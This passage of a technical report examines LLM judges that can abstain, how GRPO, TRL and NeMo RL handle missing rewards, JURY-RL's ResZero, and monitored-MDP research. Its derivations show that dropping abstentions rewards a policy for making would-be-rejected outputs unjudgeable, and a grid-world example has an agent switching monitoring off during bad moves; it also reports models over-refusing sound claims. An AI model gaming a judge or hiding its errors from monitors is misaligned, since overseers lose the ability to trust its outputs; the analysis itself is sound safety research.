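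Suppose raters would accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" for 40 of 100 comments, but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. The other 60 comments each have only one reasonable label. Judge A calls the 40 ambiguous comments toxic and gets 55 of the other 60 right. Judge B calls the 40 ambiguous comments not toxic and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Judge B matches the forced labels 85 times and Judge A only 55 times. If any reasonable label counts as correct, Judge A is better, with 95 correct to Judge B's 85.

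Forced choices also permanently lose information. If raters split evenly between two labels, half may find only the first reasonable and half only the second, or they may all find both reasonable and choose at random. Both cases produce the same split.

The 34% figure above comes from an earlier version of the paper, which compared five judges on a dataset of online comments. Each rater had given a comment only one label, so the researchers had to assume how many of the raters who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted that label. They then measured how often each judge agreed with the raters on whether to allow a comment.

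With an assumed share of 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge that best matched the forced labels, made the same decision as the raters on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small did so on 84%. The 34% is the approximate relative loss in agreement between the two, not an error rate. It also depends on the assumed share. If no such raters would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that standard selection methods can choose a judge that performs up to 31% worse.

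An "unsure" label does not fully solve this problem, because a rater who finds two labels reasonable may not be unsure at all.

### When the option causes too much abstention

Models can also overuse an "unknown" option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third answer, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 79% to 59%. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four options had little effect.

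The models abstained almost as often when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". When the researchers removed the extra option and asked again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when asked why they had abstained, the models described the question as unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time.

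Ling and colleagues conclude that the option itself triggers much of the abstention. But the abstentions still contained some information, because judging from the averages, the models were right on about 91% of the questions they answered and 66% of those they declined. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8, a model should decline a question it has a 66% chance of getting right. The models may also have used the irrelevant words to express doubt, since one explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

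These models were solving problems, not evaluating another model's output. But their task is close to fact-checking, where a judge decides whether given evidence supports a claim, so a judge might overuse the option in the same way.

### Training a model to report insufficient evidence

If prompts are unreliable, training might help. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to recognize when evidence does not support a causal claim, for instance because a survey left out people who did not respond. The training began with 1,063 example answers and continued with GRPO, using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward.

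The main test told the model to act on a flawed analysis without asking whether the analysis was sound. A separate test measured false refusals on 281 sound claims:

| Model | Correct refusals of flawed claims | False refusals of sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 8.9% |
| After training | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trained on mismatched claims and answers | 5% | 91.1% |
| General reasoning model | 10% | 28.5% |

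The model trained on mismatched examples refused most sound claims but hardly ever refused a flawed claim correctly. The properly trained model improved on both measures. Reinforcement learning may not have contributed to these gains, because the model had already reached 100% after learning from the example answers.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from 40 outputs generated from eight task templates, and the training examples came from the same types of task. Yin did not document whether any test items also appeared in training, and only five of the sound claims were explicitly held out. Other AI models rated the refusals, not human experts. Finally, Yin trained a model to refuse to act on a bad claim, which is different from training a judge to abstain on another model's output.

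Before training, the model correctly rejected 75% to 85% of flawed claims when the prompt explicitly asked it to evaluate them, so much of the improvement came from applying an ability it already had. The AI judge used for the reward was also unreliable. It rated 56.2% of the mismatched model's answers as correct, compared with 5% in the separate ratings.

### What an "unsure" option delivers

An "unsure" option lets a judge report doubt that a forced choice would hide, and these reports are somewhat informative. But the judge may still pick an answer when it is in doubt, or abstain when the case is decidable. How much each error matters depends on how common undecidable cases are.

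More than half the claims in Xu's AVeriTeC sample were conflicting, compared with only 38 of the 500 in the development set that supplied part of the sample. On the sample, the panel gave the conflict label to 77% of conflicting claims, 17% of one-sided claims and 14% of claims with insufficient evidence. If those rates held for all 500 development claims, the panel would give the conflict label to about 29 conflicting claims and about 78 others, so only 27% of its conflict labels would be right. It would still choose a side on about seven conflicting claims.

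A developer who wants to rely on such an option therefore has to measure missed and false abstentions on labeled cases that resemble the judge's workload, with the same prompt and technical setup the judge will use. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, the verdicts differed 22% of the time.

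## What the training algorithm does with a missing reward

The rule for handling a judge's abstentions can push the policy toward or away from outputs the judge cannot assess, even though the rule may take only a line of code.

### One group, four treatments

Suppose a policy produces eight rollouts for one prompt, and the judge accepts three, rejects two and abstains on three. An acceptance is worth 1 and a rejection 0. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

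| Treatment of an abstention | Three accepted | Two rejected | Three abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Score it 0.5 | +1.12 | −1.44 | −0.16 |
| Score it 0.6, the mean of the five judged rollouts | +1.03 | −1.55 | 0 |
| Drop the rollout | +0.82 | −1.22 | none |

Scoring an abstention as 0 treats it the same as a rejection. If the judge abstained because an answer concerned an event after the judge's training data ends, the answer may well be correct, but training still pushes the policy away from it. Accepted outputs benefit the most, but rejected ones are also penalized less, because the three extra zeros lower the group mean from 0.6 to 0.375.

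A score of 0.5 for an abstention can encourage or discourage the rollout, depending on the group's mean. In this group the mean is 0.5625, so the rollouts the judge abstained on are slightly below average and training mildly discourages them. On a harder prompt, the judge might accept one rollout, reject four and abstain on three. The mean is then 0.3125, and each rollout the judge abstained on gets an advantage of +0.54. In general, training encourages these rollouts whenever rejections outnumber acceptances in the group.

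Giving abstentions the mean reward of the judged rollouts has nearly the same effect as dropping them. Either way, the software compares the judged rollouts with a mean of 0.6, and the abstentions have no direct effect. The advantages differ only by a constant factor of about 1.26, because the standard deviation covers eight rollouts in the first case and five in the second.

Dropping the rollouts on which the judge abstains can leave too little to compare. If the judge accepts three rollouts and abstains on the other five, dropping the five leaves three equal rewards, and every advantage is zero. Scoring the abstentions as 0 instead gives the accepted outputs an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77, although the judge found nothing wrong with the others. That group can teach the policy only to produce outputs that the judge can assess.

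### Which changes to the outputs pay off

A single group shows the immediate push on each rollout. Working out what quantity each treatment increases helps show where training leads over many groups. The derivation below is original to this report and needs only the standard policy gradient formula. It ignores clipping, which limits the size of each update, and division by the standard deviation, and it assumes that the judge does not change.

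For a given prompt, let A be the probability that the judge accepts the policy's output, and J the probability that it gives any verdict. The probability of a rejection is then J − A, and the probability of an abstention is 1 − J. If an abstention earns a fixed credit a, the average reward is:

A × 1 + (J − A) × 0 + (1 − J) × a = A + a(1 − J)

Subtracting the group mean does not change the average direction of the update, so training increases this quantity. When a rejected output becomes unjudgeable, A stays the same and J falls, so the policy gains a. When an accepted output becomes unjudgeable, the policy loses 1 − a.

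If the software drops abstentions, it compares each judged rollout with the judged mean, which is A/J on average. The average update then points in this direction:

(gradient of A) − (A/J) × (gradient of J)

The first term comes from rewarding accepted outputs, and the second comes from subtracting the mean from every judged output. By the quotient rule, the whole expression equals J times the gradient of A/J. Dropping abstentions therefore trains the policy to raise its acceptance rate among judged outputs. The policy can do that by getting more outputs accepted or by making outputs unjudgeable when the judge would have rejected them.

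Here are the quantities for the eight-rollout example, treating the shares in the group as probabilities:

| Change to one output | Abstention scores 0: A | Abstention scores 0.5: A + 0.5(1 − J) | Abstention dropped: A/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.600 |
| Rejected becomes accepted | 0.500 | 0.688 | 0.800 |
| Rejected becomes unjudgeable | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Accepted becomes unjudgeable | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
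| Unjudgeable becomes accepted | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.667 |

When the software drops abstentions, making one of the two rejected outputs unjudgeable raises A/J from 0.60 to 0.75, which is three quarters of the gain from correcting that output. Making both unjudgeable would raise A/J to 1.00 with no more accepted outputs.

The gradient under a fixed credit is (gradient of A) − a × (gradient of J). Comparing this with the expression for dropping shows that, at any moment, dropping abstentions has the same effect as giving them a credit equal to the current acceptance rate. An unjudgeable output is worth 0.9 of an accepted one if the judge accepts 90% of the outputs it assesses, and 0.1 if it accepts 10%. So when abstentions are dropped, the incentive to avoid judgment is strongest on prompts where the policy already does well. Leaving an output unjudged is worth more than having it judged whenever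 its chance of acceptance is below the current rate.

Scoring abstentions as 0 removes this incentive, since making a rejected output unjudgeable does not raise its reward. But good outputs that the judge cannot assess also score 0. In the last row of the table, replacing a correct but uncheckable answer with one the judge accepts raises the reward as much as correcting a wrong answer. The policy may respond by explaining its answers more clearly, but it may also leave out true claims that are too recent or too obscure for the judge. A score below zero would make an abstention worse than a rejection, so the policy would earn more reward for a plainly wrong answer than for one the judge cannot assess.

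These incentives matter only if the policy can influence when the judge abstains. If the judge abstains because of the prompt, for example because the reference answer is missing, then J is the same whatever the policy writes. The policy also has to produce unjudgeable outputs before training can reinforce them. Dropping a rollout spares similar outputs the penalty that rejected outputs receive, so they become more common relative to rejected ones, but it does not directly make them more likely. The algebra cannot show whether real policies find and use such outputs.

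On the hardest prompts, where the judge accepts nothing, dividing by the standard deviation turns even a small credit for abstentions into a large incentive. Suppose the judge rejects five rollouts and abstains on three, and the developer gives each abstention a credit of 0.01. The group has only two different rewards, and the division stretches the gap between them to a standard size. The abstentions get an advantage of +1.29, exactly what three accepted answers would have received. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, so the size of the credit matters again.

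### What existing software does

In TRL, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face, a reward function returns one number per output, or None to mark a missing reward. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, the trainer then leaves that function out when it calculates the output's reward.

The feature is meant for training on several kinds of task at once. In the documentation's example, one function scores math problems and returns None for coding problems, and another does the reverse. All rollouts in a GRPO group answer the same prompt, so they all lack the same part of the reward and can be compared fairly.

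If a judge abstains on only some rollouts in a group by returning None, the trainer keeps those rollouts and, by default, sums the rewards from the other functions, so the abstention counts as 0. The effect depends on the judge's scale. Suppose a format check gives every rollout 0.2. If the judge gives 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, an accepted rollout totals 1.2, while a rejected one and an abstention both total 0.2. If the judge gives +1 and −1, as the functions in the documentation do, the totals are 1.2 for an acceptance, −0.8 for a rejection and 0.2 for an abstention, which is halfway between the other two.

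Sometimes a rollout has no reward, because the only judge abstained or because every reward function returned None. The trainer's source code, Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, converts each None to NaN ("not a number", a standard marker for a missing value). If every function returns None for an output, the code logs a warning that at least one should return a valid reward. It therefore treats this case as a probable mistake rather than a reasonable verdict. Anyone who wants to use None for abstentions should check what number the trainer uses afterwards, because the sum of no terms is normally 0, which on a 0-to-1 scale is the score for a rejection.

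The mistake is easy to make. In the documentation's example, the dataset labels its coding problems "code", but the coding function looks for "coding", so both functions return None for every coding problem.

TRL also has a built-in math checker that can abstain. According to a copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify, it returns None if it cannot parse the reference answer. Abstaining is sensible here because the problem is in the reference answer, not the policy's output. The abstention affects all rollouts for the prompt equally, so the policy cannot gain anything by causing it.

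Another approach is to record whether a training example counts separately from its reward, so that no reward value has to also mean "ignore this". In NeMo RL, a training library from NVIDIA, each example has a number that multiplies its contribution to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* explains that setting this number to 0 masks out the example, for instance because it is invalid.

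To drop a single rollout from a group, though, the software has to leave it out of the group mean as well as mask its loss. Suppose it masks the three abstentions in the example, but their placeholder rewards of 0 still count toward the mean. The accepted rollouts then get advantages of +1.29 and the rejected ones −0.77, as if the abstentions had scored 0, but the abstentions themselves contribute no gradient. In the derivation, the judged outputs are now compared with A instead of A/J, so an unjudgeable output is worth 0.375 of an accepted one instead of 0.6, which weakens the incentive to avoid judgment but does not remove it.

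Standard training metrics can hide missing rewards. TRL reports the share of samples whose group had no variation in reward. According to its documentation, a lack of variation is a sign that the answers were all correct or all incorrect. But a group would also have no variation if the judge abstained on every rollout and the software filled in the same number each time. Logging the abstention rate separately is safer, and TRL lets reward functions report such extra metrics.

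### Truncated outputs as a comparable case

Developers already face a similar choice with outputs that are too long. They set a maximum length for training, and an output that reaches it is cut off, often before the final answer. A verifier that finds no final answer gives the output a score of 0, but that score is little evidence of whether the reasoning was sound. The developer can keep the 0 or mask the output.

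In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which penalizing truncated outputs added noise to the reward, and another in which masking them helped with short length limits but not with long ones. TRL offers masking as an option, but it is off by default.

The derivation above suggests a possible explanation, though it is a guess. Masking lets an output that was heading for a rejection avoid the penalty by running past the limit. With a short limit, this may matter less than the benefit of not penalizing good reasoning that needed more room. With a long limit, an unfinished output is more likely to be stuck, so masking more often removes a warranted penalty.

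The comparison with judges is also imperfect, because software can detect with certainty that an output hit the length limit, whereas a judge's decision to abstain depends on an estimate of its own reliability. But in both cases, the best way to treat unscored outputs depends on what share of them would have been good, and that share can change as the policy learns.

### When the whole group lacks a verdict

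If the judge abstains on all eight rollouts, giving them all the same reward produces no learning signal, whether that reward is 0, 0.5 or 1. The developer can skip the group, get a verdict from another source, or build a reward from the outputs themselves. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) took the last approach in *JURY-RL*, where they trained on math problems without an answer key.

In their method, the policy produces eight rollouts, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. The software then tries to verify this one answer with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. One AI model makes up to eight attempts to translate the problem and the candidate answer into a formal statement. Another checks whether a translation has the same meaning as the original. A third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, which Lean checks.

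Each problem has one right answer, so if a proof passes, every rollout with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. One successful check is enough to score the whole group, which also limits the time spent on verification. Early in training, verification added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took about 100. The added time fell later because the system stores and reuses its results.

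If no proof passes, the verifier returns 0, and Chen and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive. Rewarding the most common answer anyway would risk reinforcing a shared mistake, so they use a substitute called ResZero. Let α be the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer, and c a small constant. The rewards are:

most common answer: −cα + cα²

any other answer: α × (z − average z) + cα²

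For each minority rollout, z is the share of the other minority rollouts that gave the same answer. The term cα² makes the rewards in the group add up to zero.

For example, suppose four rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20. The most common answer is 12, so α is 0.5. Each rollout that answered 15 has three other minority rollouts to compare with, and two of them agree, so its z is 2/3. The rollout that answered 20 has a z of 0. The average z over the four minority rollouts is 0.5. With c at 0.01, the value in the experiments, the results are:

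| Answer | Rollouts | ResZero reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| 15 | 3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

Chen and colleagues describe ResZero as penalizing the unverified majority, but in this group the penalty is tiny. The update mostly pushes the model toward 15 and away from 20, and the only evidence for 15 is that it got more votes than 20. The paper's example has the same pattern of votes but sets c to 0.1, which increases the penalty on the majority to −0.24.

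The effect is very different when only one rollout disagrees. If seven answer 12 and one answers 15, the rewards are about −0.001 and +0.008. GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns these into −0.38 for each rollout in the majority and +2.65 for the other one. Rewarding the majority would have given the same numbers with the signs reversed. Chen and colleagues warn that majority voting penalizes minority answers more heavily as agreement grows. By the same arithmetic, ResZero rewards a single disagreeing rollout more strongly as the majority grows.

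That helps if the majority answer was wrong, but a 0 from the verifier does not prove that it was. The answer may be wrong, the translation may have failed, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. On the training problems, the system verified 88.0% of correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it verified were correct. At those rates, if 700 of 1,000 majority answers were correct, the system would verify 616 of them, along with 113 wrong answers. That would leave 271 "inconclusive" groups. In 84 of them, or 31%, the majority answer would be correct and ResZero would push the policy away from it.

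Some of these failures happen because the prover makes too few attempts. On a set of 500 math problems, it verified 87.6% of correct answers with 16 attempts and 91.1% with 64. Translation fails more often on harder problems. It succeeded on 95.4% of that set but only 66.7% of problems from AIME 2025, a competition for high-school students. Chen and colleagues call translation failures conservative because they lead to ResZero rather than a reward for an unverified majority answer. But ResZero still rewards unverified minority answers. A system that also tried to prove the candidate answer wrong could distinguish some wrong answers from correct ones it had failed to prove.

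The 113 wrong answers are a separate problem. Lean can check a proof perfectly and still accept a wrong answer if the formal statement does not match the original problem. Because these answers were accepted, changing how abstentions are treated does not affect them. Wrong answers still made up a smaller share of accepted answers than with the AI judge that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, which was correct on 75.9% of the answers it accepted.

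### How much the substitute reward matters

Chen and colleagues compared ResZero with three other rewards for groups without a proof. One gave every rollout 0, which amounts to skipping the group. Another rewarded a randomly chosen answer, and the last rewarded the most common answer despite the failed check. They trained three models on 7,500 math problems and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks in math, coding, instruction following and general knowledge:

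| Reward when there is no proof | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Zero for all | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Most common answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| *For comparison:* majority voting without proofs | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| *For comparison:* training with an answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
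| *For comparison:* before training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |

ResZero had the highest average of the four on every model and roughly matched training with an answer key. Skipping the group achieved most of ResZero's improvement over the untrained model in each case, and its average was 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points lower. On Qwen2.5-7B, skipping did better than ResZero on three of the nine benchmarks.

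One comparison in the table is a reason to be careful with differences of this size. According to the paper's formulas, rewarding the most common answer when no proof passes is the same as majority voting, because rollouts with that answer get 1 whether or not a proof passes. Yet the rows for the two methods differ by 4.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 7.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

Chen and colleagues attribute the worse result to reinforcing false agreement after a failed check, but majority voting reinforces it equally. The gap must come from something else, such as chance differences between training runs or implementation details. Majority voting is known to be unstable, so its results may vary more than the other methods' results. Even so, ResZero's lead over skipping is small compared with this gap, and the main evidence for the lead is that it appears on all three models.

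The evidence that ResZero preserves variety is more direct. On Qwen3-1.7B, policies trained by majority voting soon settled on one answer per problem, while those trained with JURY-RL kept producing several. Across the math benchmarks, the chance that at least one of several samples was correct averaged 59.4% after training with JURY-RL and 55.4% after training with an answer key. Both results fit the formula, which moves probability from the most common answer toward alternatives.

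A verifier's doubtful verdicts can also help without deciding the reward on their own. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a weak verifier that was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. When the researchers used its verdicts to give some votes more weight, training beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. When they used the same verdicts to filter out answers, the results got worse.

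## Learning when some rewards are never observed

The rules in the last section deal with a missing reward inside one group of rollouts. Older research addresses the more general question of whether a learner can find the best behavior at all if it never sees some of its rewards. Most of the experiments use small grid worlds, not language models. The learner is an agent that moves between states by taking actions, and each action earns a reward.

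### From occasional feedback to paid feedback

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the problem with a cleaning robot. A user could judge the robot's work accurately by examining the office for hours, but nobody has time to do that after every cleaning. The paper frames such cases as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at the task), but its performance in all of them counts.

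Learning only from the episodes with a visible reward is slow, so the paper suggests training a model to predict the missing rewards. As a simple first experiment, it proposes revealing the reward in a random 10% of episodes. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies a related case, in which the reward is available in some settings and the agent must also succeed in others where it is not.

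An agent might also choose when to see its reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, put a price on each look. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial where the treatments are cheap but a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 per patient. If the agent doesn't pay, it receives ⊥ and its beliefs about the rewards stay the same. The unseen reward still counts toward its total:

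total = sum of (reward − c × i)

Here c is the price of a look, and i is 1 if the agent paid and 0 if it did not.

Standard exploration methods fail on this problem. An optimistic agent assumes that uncertain actions are as good as they could plausibly be, while an agent using Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rewards at random. Both agents then plan as if they knew the rewards, so they see no benefit in giving up reward to observe them and never do so.

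A better agent weighs what it gives up to observe a reward against how much the information could improve its choices. If every route passes through a state, that state's reward cannot affect the choice of route and is not worth observing. When the agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, Krueger and colleagues show that it should observe rewards for a while and then stop for good, because after skipping an observation it knows no more than before and has less time left to use anything it learns.

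Learning is also slower when observing a reward means a deduction from the learner's total. In the worst case, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option grows like n^(2/3) over n steps, instead of n^(1/2) without the deduction. Over a million steps, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

### The environment and the monitor

An agent cannot always buy a look. The person who gives feedback may be out, or a sensor may be broken. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, cover such cases by splitting the agent's world in two. The environment produces a reward after every action, and a monitor determines whether the agent sees it. Their example is a household robot that learns from its owner's feedback:

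| Symbol | Meaning | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| sᵉ, aᵉ | State of the environment and the agent's action in it | Where the robot and the dishes are; washing a dish |
| rᵉ | Environment reward, which always exists | How good or bad the action was |
| sᵐ, aᵐ | State of the monitor and the agent's action toward it | Whether the owner is home; asking for feedback |
| rᵐ | Monitor reward, often a cost | The price of the owner's time |
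| r̂ᵉ | What the agent sees in place of rᵉ | A rating, or ⊥ |

The monitor function M produces what the agent sees from the true reward and the monitor's state and action: r̂ᵉ ~ M(rᵉ, sᵐ, aᵐ). Two further functions describe how the environment and the monitor change from step to step. The agent should maximize the expected sum of

γ^(t−1) × (rᵉ + rᵐ)

over all steps t, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The sum contains rᵉ, not r̂ᵉ. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it sees ⊥, but the spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner watching.

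An AI judge that abstains can fit this description. The prompt is the state, the policy's output is the action, the output's correctness is the hidden reward, and the judge is the monitor.

### Why an unseen reward is not zero

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the difference with three places in a row, A, B and C. An agent moving between A and B receives −10 in one direction and +2 in the other, so a round trip totals −8. Between B and C it receives −1 and +1, which total 0, so moving between B and C is best. The agent can turn monitoring on or off for each move without penalty. If it counts ⊥ as 0, it can turn monitoring off for the −10 move and on for the +2 move. The round trip between A and B then appears to total +2, and the agent settles on the worst route.

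An agent can learn how good its action was from a reward of 0 but not from ⊥. This problem therefore differs from the better-known problem of sparse rewards, where most rewards are 0 but the agent sees all of them.

An agent's actions can determine which rewards it sees. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of an agent that starts in a corridor next to a small coin, with a large coin at the far end. The agent sees a coin's reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins and takes the nearer one. Because it hasn't pushed the button, it sees no reward, its estimate stays high, and it takes the small coin again. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push the button during training to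 find that out.

### When an agent can learn the best policy

Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite and three conditions hold:

- The agent can get from any combined state of environment and monitor to any other.
- For every environment state and action, there is some situation in which the agent will see the reward if it explores forever.
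- The monitor is truthful, so it shows either the true reward or ⊥ and never a wrong number.

The proof uses a simple reward model that averages the rewards the agent has seen for each environment state and action. The agent uses this average whenever it sees ⊥. With enough exploration, the averages approach the true values, and ordinary reinforcement learning on them finds the best policy. The method works because the environment reward does not depend on the monitor, so what the robot learns about spills while the owner is home also applies when the owner is out.

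The researchers compared this method with four others in a nine-cell grid, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Each step with monitoring reduced the agent's total reward by 0.2. In two versions of the task, the agent could ask for monitoring at each step, and in the third, a button switched it on and off. The best policy is to reach the goal without monitoring, though in the third version the agent may have to switch it off on the way.

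| What the agent does with ⊥ | Ask for monitoring | Ask, with cells worth −10 | Button, with cells worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Skips the update | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Learns separate values for environment and monitor, and adds them | Best policy | Best policy | Failed |
| Learns separate values, and puts the environment first | Best policy | Best policy | Failed |
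| Uses the average of past rewards | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

The agent that counted an unobserved reward (⊥) as 0 walked across the −10 cells with monitoring off and accepted the penalty for monitoring solely to see the reward at the goal. The agent that skipped updates on ⊥ learned to move only while monitored. In the button version, it acted at random whenever monitoring was off because it had learned nothing in that state. All 100 runs gave these results.

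Agents that use averages still need to see the rewards often enough. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, a monitor that hid nonzero rewards at random half the time was enough to make optimistic agents settle on bad policies. The paper's method sends the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least, regardless of that pair's estimated value. It was the only one of six methods to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs across all environments and monitors.

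### Pessimism about rewards that nobody can see

If the agent can never see some reward, no amount of exploration reveals the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions. RIGHT leads to a snake and UP leads to gold bars. LEFT leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which.

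Their solution is to consider every set of rewards consistent with what the agent could ever observe, and to choose the minimax policy, which has the best worst-case result across those sets. In practice, this assigns the lowest possible value to every reward the agent can never see, so the agent chooses UP even if LEFT leads to the chest.

The rule ignores how likely the worst case is. If the gold is worth 0.1, the chest 1 and the snake −10, LEFT has the higher expected reward when the chance of a chest is above about 92%. Someone who was 99% sure of the chest would go LEFT, but the minimax policy would still go UP.

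A pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst about unseen rewards, may also give up on a reward that is only hard to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent spend some episodes seeking out actions whose rewards it has not seen, giving each action lower priority after every failed attempt. After n attempts without seeing a reward, the algorithm's estimate of the highest plausible chance of seeing one is 1 − e^(−β/n), where the constant β sets how cautious the estimate is. With β at 3, this is 26% after 10 attempts and 3% after 100.

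The researchers proved a limit on how many steps the agent does noticeably worse than the minimax policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance that the monitor shows a reward. If ρ is 5%, the limit is 20 times as high as it would be if the monitor always showed every reward it can show. They also showed, in a simpler setting, that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

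In the main experiment, the agent had to reach a treasure chest while avoiding snakes and cells whose reward it could never see. The new method found the minimax policy even when monitoring worked only 5% of the time, and it needed about 30% fewer steps if it was given a model of the monitor in advance. The 2024 exploration method kept visiting the hidden cells because it started with random estimates of their value and never observed rewards that could correct them. The new method did better in 43 of 48 further tests and about equally well in the other five.

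The main experiment favors pessimism, though, because the hidden cells really were worth −10, the lowest possible reward. It did not measure how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic when the hidden rewards are good. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older method would also eventually find the minimax policy if it started with pessimistic guesses.

### Guessing unseen rewards from similar cases

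A strict minimax agent learns nothing about an unseen case from similar cases it has seen. Neural networks can generalize from seen cases to similar unseen ones, and in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested when this helps. Their agent waters plants in a room and gets +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering one that is already wet and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

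In one test, the agent saw rewards only in the left half of the room. The researchers trained a neural network on these rewards to predict the unseen ones, and the agent watered plants properly in both halves. The network's average squared error on unseen rewards was 1.004 times its error on seen ones, so its predictions were about equally accurate in both halves. The minimax policy would have stayed out of the right half because it would treat every action there as having a reward of −1.

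The researchers then added cacti to the right half only. Watering a cactus gave a reward of −1, but the agent watered cacti about as often as plants, even though the two looked different in its input. The network's error on unseen rewards was now more than two billion times its error on seen ones. The ratio is so large mainly because the error on seen rewards was almost zero, so the network would have looked nearly perfect to anyone who checked it only against those rewards.

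A more cautious method trains 500 such networks from different random starting points, repeatedly draws ten of them and improves the policy against the most pessimistic of the ten. The researchers tested it with several new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half. A single reward model led the agent to water one of these kinds about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious policy watered it about a fifth as often, while watering familiar plants 16% to 29% more often. The method can help only if the networks' predictions differ on unfamiliar cases, because if all 500 make the same error, so does the most pessimistic one.

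### Selection bias among the judged outputs

The reward averages described above can mislead even when the monitor is truthful. Suppose an action earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the monitor shows every +1 but hides every −1. Every reward it shows is correct, and the agent sees the action's reward repeatedly, but the visible rewards average +1 while the true average is 0. The convergence proof therefore also requires that whether the monitor hides a reward is independent of the random part of that reward.

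The same problem affects anyone who estimates a policy's accuracy from a judge's verdicts. Suppose a policy produces 50 easy outputs and 50 hard ones, and the judge abstains on most of the hard ones:

| | Outputs | Judged | Right, among judged | Chance of a verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 50 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 |

Among the judged outputs, 49 of 60 are right, or 81.7%. This figure is too high if the unjudged hard outputs resemble the judged ones, because hard outputs make up half of the total but only a sixth of the verdicts. Inverse weighting corrects for this by dividing each verdict by its chance of occurring, so that each hard verdict stands for five hard outputs:

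(45 × 1 + 4 × 5) / (50 × 1 + 10 × 5) = 65/100 = 65%

A reward model that gave each of the 40 unjudged outputs the hard group's average of 0.4 would produce the same estimate, since 45 + 4 + 16 = 65.

Both methods assume that within the hard group, whether the judge assesses an output does not depend on whether the output is right. A judge may break this assumption if it abstains on confused answers and gives verdicts on clear ones. If only four of the 40 unjudged outputs are right, the true rate is 53%, but the weighted estimate is still 65%. Without the assumption, the verdicts only narrow the rate to between 49% and 89%. A policy that learns to make its wrong answers hard to assess would break the assumption further with every update.

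If the judge never assesses a hard output, there is no verdict to weight, and the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. A small chance of a verdict is almost as bad. If the judge assesses one hard output in 50, that verdict has a weight of 50 and moves the estimate to either 45% or 95%. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly warns that reweighting data from one distribution to represent another can produce very large or even infinite variance unless the two are close. Even if the judge assesses ten hard outputs and finds four right, the 95% confidence interval for hard outputs runs from about 17% to 69%, which puts the overall rate between roughly 53% and 79%.

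Weighting also magnifies the judge's mistakes. One wrongly accepted hard output raises the estimate by five percentage points, compared with one point for an easy output.

### Where a judge does not fit the model

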